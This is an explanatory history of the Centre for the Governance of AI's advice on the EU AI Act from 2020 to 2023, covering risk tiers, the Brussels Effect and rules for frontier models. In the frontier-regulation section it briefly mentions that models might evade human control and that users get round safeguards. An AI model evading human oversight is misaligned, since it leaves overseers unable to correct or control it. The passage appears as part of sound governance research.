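# The Centre for the Governance of AI and the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2023

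## GovAI's advice to the Commission and the proposal of April 2021

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research organisation in Oxford that studies how governments and companies should handle the risks of artificial intelligence. The AI Act is the European Union's regulation on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and the EU's lawmakers reached a political deal on it in December 2023 and adopted it in 2024. GovAI began advising on the law before any draft existed, with a nine-page paper that it sent to the Commission in June 2020.

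Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at the University of Oxford, founded GovAI in 2018 inside the university's Future of Humanity Institute. According to GovAI's own history, it followed two earlier groups, at Yale (2016) and Oxford (2017). GovAI left Oxford in 2021, after Dafoe had the chance of a senior job at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. GovAI explained at the time that it could not remain an Oxford centre unless he held a dual appointment, which the university would not allow. It became an independent non-profit, with Ben Garfinkel as acting director and Dafoe as president. At the relaunch, GovAI named Markus Anderljung, who had co-written the 2020 paper, as Head of Policy and Research Fellow.

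Most of GovAI's money came from philanthropy. During the Oxford years its funders included Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the European Research Council, an EU body, according to its annual report (GovAI 2020). In 2021 GovAI raised $3.8 million for the new organisation. It thanked Open Philanthropy, the investor Jaan Tallinn (through the Survival and Flourishing Fund), an anonymous donor, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Open Philanthropy gave by far the most. Its grants totalled nearly $3 million by July 2022, compared with a little over $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum wiki entry *Centre for the Governance of AI*.

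GovAI said that it took no money from private companies, but a reader of the 2021 announcement asked how a body co-led by Dafoe, who had recently joined DeepMind, could study the regulation of DeepMind's owner. GovAI answered that people with a clear conflict would recuse themselves, and that its policy work had "seldom passed judgment on whether there should be more or less regulation". But the 2020 paper, which predates the announcement by about a year, argues for the stricter rule on at least one question, that of who should check high-risk systems.

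### How the EU makes a law, and what the Commission proposed

The Commission drafts and proposes a law. The European Parliament, elected by citizens, and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, then each examine the draft and may amend it, in up to three readings. Both must approve the same text for it to become law. They usually agree on this text in trilogues, closed negotiations that the Commission also attends, according to the European Parliament. More than 85% of laws made under this procedure pass at first reading, according to the Council of the EU's *Ordinary legislative procedure*. The AI Act is a regulation, the type of EU law that applies directly in every member state.

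For the AI Act, the Commission invited outsiders to comment on a White Paper (a discussion document) in February 2020, then on a short outline of its options, and finally on the proposal of April 2021.

That proposal sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) calls unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Commission wanted to ban four practices outright:

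- subliminal manipulation likely to cause physical or psychological harm
- exploiting the age or disability of a vulnerable group in a way likely to cause such harm
- social scoring by public authorities
- live biometric identification, such as facial recognition, by police in public places, with exceptions for finding victims, averting imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and tracing suspects of serious crimes

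Much of the proposal deals with high-risk systems. Some are safety components of products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, for which EU law already required an outside safety check. Others are stand-alone systems, which the Commission listed in an annex under eight areas, including critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and migration. A company selling software for marking exams, for example, would have to identify and reduce the foreseeable risks, test the software before sale, meet standards for data and accuracy, keep technical documentation, and make human oversight possible. The software would then undergo a conformity assessment to check that it met these requirements. The company would then sign a declaration, affix the CE mark and enter the product in a public EU database. After the sale, it would have to monitor the software's performance and report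 any serious incident to the national authorities within 15 days of learning of it.

Transparency duties cover a few other cases. People must know when they are dealing with a chatbot or when a system is being used to detect their emotions, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. All other AI systems face no new duties, though companies may sign up to voluntary codes of conduct. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of the proposal, places the vast majority of AI systems in this last group and gives video games and spam filters as examples.

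A stand-alone system's place in this scheme depends on its *intended purpose*, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The rules also bind foreign providers who sell in the EU or whose systems produce output that people use there. GovAI discusses this reach beyond Europe in its 2022 report on how EU rules might spread.

### The June 2020 submission

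GovAI wrote its paper before any of this existed. Under the White Paper's cruder test, an application would count as high-risk if it belonged to a high-risk sector and the particular use was also likely to create significant risks. Biometric identification and recruitment software would count regardless of sector. Stefan Torges, Anderljung and colleagues accepted the risk-based design in GovAI's *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and mostly proposed fixes to it. The paper is GovAI's fullest known response to an EU consultation on the law.

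GovAI's most basic correction concerned the word "risk". The Commission had written of sectors where significant risks "can be expected to occur". GovAI objected that potentially catastrophic accidents are usually unlikely, so nobody "expects" them, and gave AI in nuclear power plants as its example. It wanted the standard definition, on which risk depends on both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. GovAI offered no formula, but if likelihood is multiplied by severity, a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an accident costing €100 billion averages €10 million a year, the same as a fault certain to cost €10 million every year. A test based only on likelihood would miss the accident.

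GovAI also saw a gap in the sector test. The test works for a narrow tool that clearly belongs to one sector, but cybersecurity software operates in many, and a personal assistant's abilities don't belong to any particular one. Such systems might escape scrutiny even though they pose more risk than an application confined to one sector. A footnote cites GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had published weeks earlier, and DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaZero and Agent57 as signs that AI was becoming more general. GovAI proposed no special rules for such models.

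Two further suggestions deal with harm that builds up across a population. GovAI suggested that the Commission consider counting harm to public interests, because recommendation algorithms on social media might damage democratic debate without injuring any identifiable person or violating anyone's rights. It was cautious about this point because such influence is hard to attribute, and it cited research that had not supported press reports of YouTube steering users towards radical videos. GovAI also suggested counting scale of use, so that, all else being equal, a system that deals with millions of Europeans every day would face more scrutiny than one that deals with hundreds once a week. This might also spare small firms. GovAI conceded that scale can be hard to determine, but so can the probability of an accident, which regulators estimate anyway.

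GovAI was firmer on enforcement. It supported independent conformity assessment of high-risk applications before sale. It called self-assessment insufficient, given the catastrophic risks in the category, and unfair, given the burden on small businesses, though a footnote said self-assessment might suit some tiers under a finer classification. But GovAI also quoted a RAND report that methods for testing AI were "nowhere close" to ensuring safety, a problem that independent assessors would have faced too. To address it, GovAI recommended that the EU fund research on testing and on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs.

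GovAI also proposed a central database of AI incidents, so that authorities and testing centres could learn which failures recur. Companies might not report incidents for fear of harming their reputation, so GovAI suggested allowing anonymous reports, making reporting a legal duty, or paying bounties to those who report. It based the proposal on the European Medicines Agency's repository of drug safety reports and, for an international version, on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear incident database.

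Some of GovAI's smaller recommendations were more unusual. It wanted special robustness tests for systems that interact with one another at high speed, as trading algorithms did in the 2010 "flash crash", when US markets briefly lost about a trillion dollars. It also suggested that companies disclose conflicts of interest between an AI product and its user, for instance when a virtual assistant recommends its maker's goods over better ones.

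### The recommendations against the text

| GovAI's recommendation, June 2020 | The Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Define risk by likelihood and severity | Both count in the test for stand-alone high-risk systems | Met |
| Clarify the treatment of systems that work across sectors | Intended purpose replaces the two-step sector test; no rule for systems without a specific purpose | Met in part |
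| Consider harm to public interests | The test covers health, safety and fundamental rights | Not met |
| Consider scale of use | Scale counts when the Commission decides which kinds of system to list | Met in part |
| Require independent assessment before sale | Outside checks for products that already needed them; self-assessment for most stand-alone systems | Met in part |
| Set up an incident database | Providers must report serious incidents; no shared database of them | Met in part |

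The one clear match with GovAI's advice is the legal test, which weighs severity together with probability. But in the *Explanatory Memorandum* accompanying the proposal, the European Commission described its list as a short one, limited to systems that had already proved risky in practice or probably soon would. That is close to the reasoning GovAI had criticised. The Commission named safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, and in road traffic. The nuclear plant's safety system could plausibly fall under electricity supply, though the recital on infrastructure does not mention nuclear power.

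The verdict on public interests is open to some argument, since the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, refer to harm to public interests. But under the operative articles, the Commission can add a system to the list only if it finds a risk to health and safety or to fundamental rights, and the system belongs to one of the eight existing areas. A recommendation algorithm that coarsens public debate would have trouble meeting either condition.

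The proposal takes more account of scale. It requires the Commission to consider how widely people use a kind of system and how many of them it could harm, and it exempts small providers who build credit-scoring software for their own use because the impact is so limited. But it does not compare the scale of individual applications, as GovAI had done. Two firms selling recruitment software would face the same requirements even if one had a thousand times as many users.

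GovAI's advice and the proposal differ most on who should assess AI systems. For seven of the eight areas, providers would assess their own systems without an outside body. The European Commission presented remote biometric identification as the exception, but under Article 43 even those providers could choose self-assessment if they had fully applied the official technical standards. The Commission justified self-assessment on the grounds that expertise in auditing AI was still scarce. GovAI had drawn the opposite conclusion from much the same fact. The Commission kept the power to require outside assessment later, once there were enough qualified assessors, so the disagreement may have been partly about timing.

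The proposal's public database registers high-risk systems, not incidents as GovAI wanted. The proposal does make incident reporting mandatory, which GovAI had suggested as an incentive, but it creates no common repository. Reports go to national authorities, which pass information on to the Commission. The transparency duties don't include GovAI's idea about conflicts of interest. They would require telling users that an assistant is a machine, but not that its maker profits from its advice.

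None of the matches is good evidence that the Commission followed GovAI. The White Paper drew 1,215 contributions, 152 of them on behalf of academic and research institutions, and most respondents favoured a risk-based approach. The definition of risk that GovAI recommended came from the Commission's own 2015 methodology, which GovAI cited. Another respondent, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank at a law firm, also saw several of its recommendations in the draft, including self-assessment by industry, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CIPL Responds to the EU Commission's Consultation on the Draft AI Act*. More than half of the respondents with a view on enforcement, especially business associations, had favoured self-assessment before sale combined with official checks afterwards. Showing influence would require stronger evidence, such as a drafter's account or wording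 that could only have come from GovAI's paper.

### The consultation of 2021

The Commission's feedback period on the finished proposal closed on 6 August 2021 with 304 responses, according to the legal news service JD Supra. GovAI does not appear to have sent one. Web searches turn up no such response, and GovAI's annual report for 2021 lists none. The omission is some evidence that GovAI didn't respond, because it had listed its White Paper submission the year before, but checking the Commission's register of respondents would settle the question. GovAI was also leaving Oxford that summer, which may be why it didn't respond, though this is a guess.

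Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), writing as academics at Cambridge and the Universitat Politècnica de València, covered much of the same ground as GovAI in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*. Two of the six, Jess Whittlestone and Haydn Belfield, co-wrote other work with Anderljung that year, but the submission is not GovAI's. Like GovAI, Clarke and colleagues asked for a European incident database and for attention to societal harm. They went further than GovAI's footnote on general-purpose systems. They found it unclear which company would have to meet the high-risk requirements if one built a general language model like GPT-3 and another adapted it for decisions in a court or a hospital, and they urged the Commission to settle this before such systems dominated the market. The Council and the Parliament later returned to this question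 in their amendments.

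## The 2022 report on how EU rules might spread

While the Parliament and the Council were considering the proposal, GovAI studied the AI Act's possible effects outside the EU. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) concluded that parts of the law would probably spread in two ways. Some companies would sell EU-compliant products in countries that don't require them (a de facto Brussels Effect), and some governments would adopt rules influenced by the EU's (a de jure Brussels Effect).

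Charlotte Siegmann was an economics fellow at the University of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and Anderljung had co-written GovAI's 2020 paper. Their report was general research, not a submission to lawmakers, but they urged EU policymakers to be especially careful with rules that might shape AI far beyond Europe.

They had a practical motive. They wanted to know how valuable it was to work on EU policy as a way of reducing the risks from advanced AI. They laid out the case for such work as a chain of premises:

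1. EU rules will affect how advanced AI turns out, at least where the rules apply.
2. People can influence those rules for the better.
3. The rules will spread around the world.
4. If all of this is true, people who want to shape AI's effects on the world should try to improve the rules.

They already thought most of this was likely but doubted that the rules would spread, so they studied that question. They also recognized that the last premise could fail, because other work might do far more good than a marginal improvement to EU law.

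### What comes from Bradford

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels Effect in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book. Companies rarely want to give up the EU market, and making one product for the whole world is often cheaper than making two. They may therefore follow EU rules everywhere, even where no government asks them to. Bradford showed this happening in competition policy, environmental standards, health and safety, data protection and online hate speech, according to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, an academic article on the AI Act and global standards.

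Bradford's theory has five conditions: a large market, the capacity to regulate, strict rules, inelastic targets (ones that can't easily move away), and products that are hard to divide into regional versions. Siegmann and Anderljung kept this structure but widened it. They added the presence of multinationals and the degree of competition to market size, broke capacity and inelasticity into smaller parts, and turned the last condition into a comparison of costs. They also treated spread as a matter of degree, so one requirement of the AI Act might spread beyond Europe even if another doesn't.

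### The company's choice

A company facing a new EU rule first has to decide whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it must build a compliant version. It can then sell that version everywhere or keep a non-compliant one for other markets, which is called differentiation. In the model, it sells the compliant version everywhere if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

All of these amounts concern business outside the EU. R₁ is the revenue from the compliant version, and V₁ is the part of the compliance cost that grows with sales. R₂ and V₂ are the corresponding amounts for the non-compliant version. F is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with that version, and D is the cost of maintaining two products. The fixed cost of complying with EU law doesn't appear, because the company pays it either way. The model assumes that an EU-compliant product automatically meets every other country's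 law. If another country passed a conflicting rule, the company would need a second version anyway.

In an invented example, a company sells recruitment software and earns €20 million a year outside the EU. If it sold its EU-compliant version there, it would lose 2% of those sales, or €400,000, because some customers prefer a cheaper or faster rival. It would also spend €200,000 a year on extra staff to oversee the system, for a total loss of €600,000 a year. This counts lost sales as lost profit and ignores other countries' rules. The table varies the cost of a second version and the number of customers who leave.

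| Invented case | Yearly cost of a second version | Yearly loss from selling the compliant version everywhere | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance means retraining the model on new data | €1.5 million | €600,000 | One version |
| Compliance means adding a filter after training | €100,000 | €600,000 | Two versions |
| Compliance means retraining, and 10% of non-EU sales disappear | €1.5 million | €2.2 million | Two versions |

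The size of the company's non-EU sales also matters. In the first case, the compliant version costs the company 3% of those sales, so if they passed €50 million and nothing else changed, keeping a second version would become cheaper. Siegmann and Anderljung likewise said that a bigger market outside the EU makes a de facto effect less likely. This is in some tension with their forecast that the effect is particularly likely at large US technology companies. They expected such companies to earn too much in the EU to leave and to find it easy to settle on a common policy, but keeping two versions could still be cheaper.

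### The five determinants

**Market properties.** Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at no less than 15%, using three rough methods. European spending on AI was about $17 billion out of $85 billion worldwide in 2021, or 20%, though this included countries outside the EU such as Norway. The Commission had arrived at 22% by assuming that AI follows the software market, and the EU's share of world GDP was 15%. (In their conclusion they gave a range of 5 to 20% without explaining the difference.)

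The high-risk requirements would cover only a small part of this market. The Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI systems in the EU would be high-risk, and Siegmann and Anderljung treated this as a share of the EU market. If the EU has a fifth of the world market, that comes to 1–3% of the world total. Companies must also sell in several regions for EU rules to spread abroad through their products. EU chemicals regulation spread through a global industry, but EU metals regulation did not, because most metal companies sell regionally.

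**Stringency.** EU rules can change products abroad only if they are stricter than local rules in at least one respect. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU to be stricter than the US. They drew on the political scientist David Vogel, who found that the US regulated risk more strictly from the 1960s until about 1990, when the EU began to overtake it. They found weaker support in polls. In 2019, 64% of respondents to a European poll thought the EU had regulated big technology companies too little, while 48% of Americans wanted more regulation. But similar shares of Europeans (88%) and Americans (82%) agreed that robots and AI require careful management.

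**Regulatory capacity** covers expertise, consistency across member states, the power to punish, and the advantage of moving first. The signs for the EU were mixed. The Commission's draft required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is nearly impossible. It allowed fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, but the Commission expected each member state to hire only 1 to 25 extra people to enforce the law. Moving first helps because companies have already paid to comply with the EU's rules, and other governments have a reason to keep theirs compatible.

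Demand is **inelastic** if customers keep buying when a product becomes more expensive or less useful. The Commission estimated that its rules would add 6–10% to the cost of investing in high-risk systems, and a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17%. Buyers in the EU can't avoid the added cost by importing, since imports face the same rules. Suppliers have more freedom, and small ones in particular might launch late in the EU or not at all.

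Outside the EU, a compliant product competes with non-compliant ones, so its success depends a lot on whether customers think compliance makes it better. Customers might think so, especially if they can't judge its safety themselves. For example, New Zealand has no national product safety mark, and consumers there treat the EU's CE mark as a sign of quality.

The **cost of differentiation** depends largely on how early in development the EU and non-EU versions of a product have to split. Siegmann and Anderljung called an early split "early forking". A developer typically chooses a design, collects data, trains a model, adapts it to a task, tests it and gives it an interface. A duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot affects only the last step, so the developer can show a notice to users with EU internet addresses and leave the rest of the system unchanged. In 2019, Tesla similarly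 used a software update to limit its Autopilot driver-assistance system only in Europe.

But if a rule concerns the training data, the developer may have to collect new data and train a second model. It then has to test, document and update both models for as long as it sells them. Each model has fewer users whose data could improve it and fewer customers to cover its fixed costs, which can be large. One estimate put the cost of training GPT-3 at $4.6 million.

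Even with early forking, a company may not apply EU rules worldwide. Human oversight may require more staff as sales grow, which would make it expensive to extend the rules beyond the EU. A company that already sells different regional versions also has less to gain from a single product.

### How the rules might reach other governments

A de jure effect requires that the EU helped cause a foreign law. Resemblance to the AI Act isn't enough to show this, because two governments with the same problem may arrive at the same answer separately. The same caution applies to the similarity between GovAI's 2020 advice and the Commission's proposal. Siegmann and Anderljung described four channels through which the EU could help cause foreign laws, while earlier authors had usually discussed two.

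Through the blueprint channel, governments copy EU rules because they expect them to work or have seen them work. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this channel was the most influential, especially for smaller countries that need compatibility with the EU and have no large AI companies to object. The lawmaker in charge of an AI bill in Brazil's lower house had named the EU's efforts as the main inspiration, but the bill left more to existing sector regulators than the AI Act did.

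In the multilateralism channel, EU rules spread through negotiations and international bodies. The EU has long had influence at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes technical standards, and could build its requirements for high-risk systems into standards that companies use worldwide. But the US and China had come to see AI standards as a matter of national security and were putting more effort into them.

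A de facto effect can also lead to a de jure one. Companies that already follow EU rules everywhere have a reason to lobby for similar laws at home, so that their domestic rivals face the same costs. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear EU precedent for this, an environmental management scheme that ISO used as the model for a standard in 1996, though they found more examples that began in California. They thought EU-style federal law in the US was most likely to come through the states, whose laws would give companies a reason to want one national rule.

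The last channel is conditionality, in which the EU offers easier access in return for similar laws. Japan strengthened its privacy rules and obtained an EU decision that lets personal data flow there more freely. The AI Act proposal offered no comparable reward, so Siegmann and Anderljung considered this channel implausible for AI.

### The forecasts

The AI industry as a whole looked well suited to a de facto effect, but many of the uses the Commission had listed as high-risk did not. Governments are the main buyers for several of these uses, and others belong to regional industries. The table gives Siegmann and Anderljung's forecasts of the April 2021 proposal's de facto effect.

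| Product or rule | De facto effect | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, machinery, toys and other products under existing safety law | Likely, if the requirements are new | Medical device companies tend to make one product for the world |
| Worker management, including hiring and task allocation | Plausible | Compliance may build trust, but could also hurt performance |
| Remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and legal technology | Perhaps | Buyers of contentious products may want the strictest standard |
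| General AI systems and foundation models | Likely for some | Depends on the final law and on whether compliance affects training |
| Government uses, education, credit scoring and critical infrastructure | Probably not | Markets are mostly regional |
| Disclosure of chatbots and deepfakes | Likely for some | Disclosure is cheap everywhere, but so is limiting it to the EU |
| Ban on manipulation | Perhaps | Social media companies might have to redesign recommendation algorithms |
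| Bans on social scoring and live biometric identification | Probably not | The bans mainly concern governments |

The forecast for disclosure is hard to determine. In other passages, Siegmann and Anderljung also called the chance "modest" and the likely effect "very weak".

The report made separate forecasts for the requirements on high-risk systems. Documentation seemed likely to spread, because a company that has written it for the EU can give it to other customers at little extra cost. Improvements in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity might spread too if companies made them in the underlying model. Risk management might also spread, because much of its cost may be fixed. Consultants to the Commission had estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain.

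The data requirements could lead companies to build either a single product or regional versions. They call for changes early in development, which favours a single product. But they also require data to reflect the place where customers will use the system. If regulators took that to mean training on EU data, companies would have to build regional versions.

The Council was still debating whether to add rules for foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the high-risk requirements could reach these models even without such rules. A company using a language model to summarise job applicants' answers might require the model's developer to comply as part of their contract. The developer might also comply to protect its reputation, or because it wanted to sell a high-risk product itself. But if customers could meet the requirements by fine-tuning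 the model or filtering its output, the developer might not need to change anything. It could also forbid high-risk uses, as OpenAI did at the time for applications that help decide who gets credit, a job or housing.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought the high-risk requirements might be the most important part of the law to spread de jure, through adoption by other governments. Those governments could disagree with the EU about which systems are risky, but they would still need to decide what to require of risky systems.

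### The United States and China

Mok (2025) explains in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that Bradford's later book, *Digital Empires*, treats the US, China and the EU as powers with different models of regulation. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU's model to spread more than the other two.

The 2022 report argued that a de facto effect could well reach the US, because so many technology companies sell in both the US and the EU. Federal adoption of EU-style law seemed much less likely, since the US had rarely copied EU rules. A "Washington Effect" also seemed unlikely, because US rules would probably not be stricter than the EU's.

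They expected roughly the reverse for China. Its largest technology companies operated mainly within China, and those that sold abroad often already had separate products for foreign markets. But the Chinese government had often borrowed from EU law, including on competition, chemicals and data protection. It was unlikely to copy limits on its own use of AI, and it had already moved ahead of the EU with rules for recommendation algorithms. A "Beijing Effect" might still occur through Chinese exports or in countries whose governments shared the Communist Party's aims.

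Alex Engler had been more sceptical that June, predicting only a limited Brussels Effect in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*.

### The evidence

The forecasts combine economic theory and the researchers' judgement with three case studies of earlier EU law. The best known covers data protection. In 2012 the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf found that 19 of the 33 non-European privacy laws he examined contained at least seven of the ten elements that the EU's 1995 directive had added to earlier international agreements. After the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018, 58% of popular websites gave Americans both the right to erase their data and the right to take it elsewhere, according to a student thesis that Siegmann and Anderljung cited.

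But the GDPR had advantages that the AI Act lacks. It applies to companies anywhere that offer services to people in the EU, and it makes data transfers easier for countries with similar laws. It also affects how companies collect data, which comes early in development. Even so, WhatsApp applied some of the most criticised parts of a 2021 privacy update only outside Europe.

The second case, product liability, shows that a law can spread to other countries yet have little effect. More than a dozen countries copied the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, but in 2001 the Commission could cite barely a hundred court decisions under it across all the member states. Siegmann and Anderljung found no evidence on whether the directive had changed what companies did outside Europe.

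Product safety is the closest precedent, because the AI Act belongs largely to the same body of law and uses the same CE mark. China introduced a similar mark in 2003, and New Zealand wrote the EU's marking standards into its own law. The comparison is weaker for software, because a company can often change it for one region at little cost.

None of this measures what a second version would cost an actual AI company, the most important number in the model. The precedents may also make spread look more common than it is, since most research on the subject concerns rules that did spread. The forecasts have no probabilities or dates, and a word like "plausible" can fit almost any outcome, so it is hard to say what would prove some of them wrong.

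The law was also still changing. In June 2023, Siegmann and Anderljung (2023) summarised their findings in *The Brussels Effect and AI* and added that recent amendments covered general-purpose systems and foundation models.

### Whether a stronger effect would be desirable

When the report came out, its two authors were about 75% confident that a stronger Brussels Effect would be desirable. Governments often fear that strict rules will drive companies away, and companies may look for the weakest rules. A Brussels Effect counters this by making it profitable to follow strict rules even where the law doesn't require it. It could also give companies and governments a shared understanding of the risks.

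They saw several reasons to doubt the value of helping the EU's rules spread. If most of the world adopted the EU's approach, governments would have fewer chances to try alternatives and more trouble correcting a bad rule. The rules might also reach American companies more than Chinese ones, and might crowd out a better set of rules. They were more confident about improving the quality of EU law, which they expected to be worth more than helping it spread.

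## Rules for general-purpose and foundation models, 2022 to 2023

The Commission's proposal regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose, which made it hard to apply to models without a single purpose. Software for marking exams has a clear purpose, which is on the proposal's high-risk list. But customers of a large language model might use it to write advertisements, mark exams or assess asylum claims, and its developer may never find out which. GovAI had warned in 2020 that systems working across many sectors might escape scrutiny.

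The Commission's proposal put the duties on whoever sold the finished high-risk system. It asked suppliers of pre-trained models only to cooperate with that company "as appropriate". According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis from a research group in Grenoble, the Commission was mostly thinking of narrow models that do one task, such as classifying images. A company that sold a system based on a large language model would be responsible for a model it hadn't built and might not be able to inspect. If training had left a flaw in the model, every company using it would have to find the flaw and work around it separately.

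### The Council's drafts

Three successive Council presidencies, which rotate among member states every six months, treated general-purpose AI differently. Slovenia's draft of November 2021 excluded it. France's draft of June 2022 extended some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use in high-risk ways. Under the Czech presidency, the Council adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022. The position kept the link to high-risk uses but left the details to an implementing act, a set of rules that the Commission would write later.

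The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) read the Czech text as stricter than the French one because the Czech text applied all of the high-risk requirements to these systems. But it required the Commission to "specify and adapt" those requirements, so nobody could know how strict they would be. A developer could also avoid the requirements by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms, as OpenAI already did for some uses.

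OpenAI had released ChatGPT only days before the Council adopted its position. By January it had more than 100 million users.

### What Article 9 asks for

Article 9, on risk management, was one of the requirements the Council wanted to extend to general-purpose systems. Jonas Schuett's *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) interpreted the article paragraph by paragraph. Schuett was a research fellow at GovAI, a research affiliate of the Legal Priorities Project and a doctoral candidate at Goethe University Frankfurt. He wanted to help companies comply and to inform EU lawmakers' revisions and the technical standards that would follow.

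Article 9 requires providers to look for the risks that remain after they meet the Act's other requirements, on matters such as data and human oversight. Schuett used the example of a language model that produces toxic language. The provider estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider first tries to change the model, perhaps by training it further. If that doesn't work well enough, it adds a safety filter. It also informs users about the remaining danger, then assesses the risk again. Schuett concluded that a provider who can't make the risk acceptable has to stop, although Article 9 doesn't state this. A company that broke these rules could be fined €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

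The article doesn't define "risk" or explain when a risk is foreseeable or acceptable, or which tests a provider should use. Schuett suggested that the more harm a risk could do, the harder a provider should have to look for it. Under that rule, it should be extremely difficult to claim that a catastrophe was unforeseeable.

The Council's draft instead limited the search for risks to those "most likely to occur" given the system's intended purpose. Schuett treated this as a clarification, but the limit has much the same weakness that GovAI had criticised in the White Paper.

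Schuett proposed three amendments. Providers would have to assign responsibility for risk management within the company and check whether it works, for example through an internal audit. The law would also make clear that they must reduce risks to individuals, groups and society, not just risks to themselves.

He left general-purpose AI aside as "highly disputed", but his reading of Article 9 shows why it would be hard to apply to such AI. A provider has to consider a system's intended purpose and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. A general model has almost too many of these to list, while those for exam software might fit on a page.

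### Parliament's Article 28b

Parliament adopted its position later than the Council, so it had time to respond to ChatGPT. Its position of 14 June 2023 included a new Article 28b on foundation models, with duties that applied regardless of how customers used the model. Developers would have to reduce the dangers they could foresee, both to people's health, safety and basic rights and to the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have to involve independent experts and document any risks they couldn't remove. Developers of generative models would have further duties, including publishing a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

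The Brussels think tank Bruegel warned in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* that applying every duty to every developer could entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which already had a considerable lead.

### GovAI's proposal for frontier models

The month after Parliament's vote, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposed rules for a much smaller group of models. These "frontier AI models" were highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Such a model might evade human control, for example, or help a non-expert make a biological weapon.

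Four of the 24 authors listed GovAI as an affiliation. Others worked at universities, think tanks and a law firm, and several worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, companies that such rules could bind. Not every author endorsed every claim. They wrote for governments in general but thought their ideas applied most directly to the United States. They named the US and the UK as natural leaders, and avoided the term "general-purpose AI" so that readers wouldn't confuse their category with the AI Act's.

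They based their case on three problems:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** A model's overall performance improves fairly smoothly with more computing power, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. Users find more after release, sometimes just by telling the model to reason step by step.
- **Deployment safety.** Users keep finding ways around safeguards. Many abilities also have both good and bad uses, and a developer can't always tell them apart.
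- **Proliferation.** When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in 2023, users posted it online within a week. Researchers at Stanford then spent less than $600 adapting it to imitate ChatGPT.

Some researchers disputed the claim that abilities appear suddenly. They argued that the jumps mostly come from tests that score an answer as either right or wrong, and that finer measures show gradual progress. Anderljung and colleagues replied that whether an answer is right is often what matters, and that nobody knows in advance which finer measure will predict it.

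If the three problems are real, regulating only the use of AI in sensitive sectors isn't enough, because criminals and hostile governments won't follow those rules. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted regulation to begin during development. Governments would need a process for writing and updating safety standards, a way to see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards. Enforcement could range from voluntary certification to fines and licences. They thought licences were warranted only for the highest-risk activities and could be excessive for the models of the time.

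They also proposed initial standards. Developers would test a model for dangerous capabilities, check how reliably they could control it, bring in outside experts, and keep reassessing the model after release. The results would determine how they could release the model. A model without severe risks would need no extra restrictions. If it had both dangerous and safe uses, the developer might have to check customers' identities or forbid some applications. If the developer couldn't reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it shouldn't release the model and should consider deleting it.

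Anderljung and colleagues made no definite recommendation about which models to cover. One simple option was to include any foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which they estimated would cost around $100 million or more. Developers could tell before training whether a model would be covered, and any developer able to pay for so much computing could probably afford to comply. But as algorithms improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations. A fixed threshold would therefore miss a growing number of capable models, so Anderljung and colleagues suggested that it could fall over time.

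### The November dispute and the December deal

The trilogues had to reconcile the Council's approach, which still depended on high-risk uses, with Parliament's rules for every foundation model. In October 2023, foundation models were one of three main obstacles to a deal, as Fleming-Jones reported in *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues* (2023). Parliament and Spain, which then held the Council presidency, proposed a tiered system with stricter rules for "high-impact" models. Negotiators made some progress on this, according to Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*

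The talks deadlocked on 10 November. Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter regulation of foundation models, according to Bareis (2023). The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* explains that France and Germany in particular wanted much lighter rules than Parliament and the Commission did.

The deal of 8 December kept the tiers. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* bases its account of the deal on a compromise text that leaked the day before. All developers of general-purpose AI models (the term that replaced "foundation models") would have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies building on their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models that posed systemic risk would also have to evaluate those models, assess and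 reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from cyberattacks.

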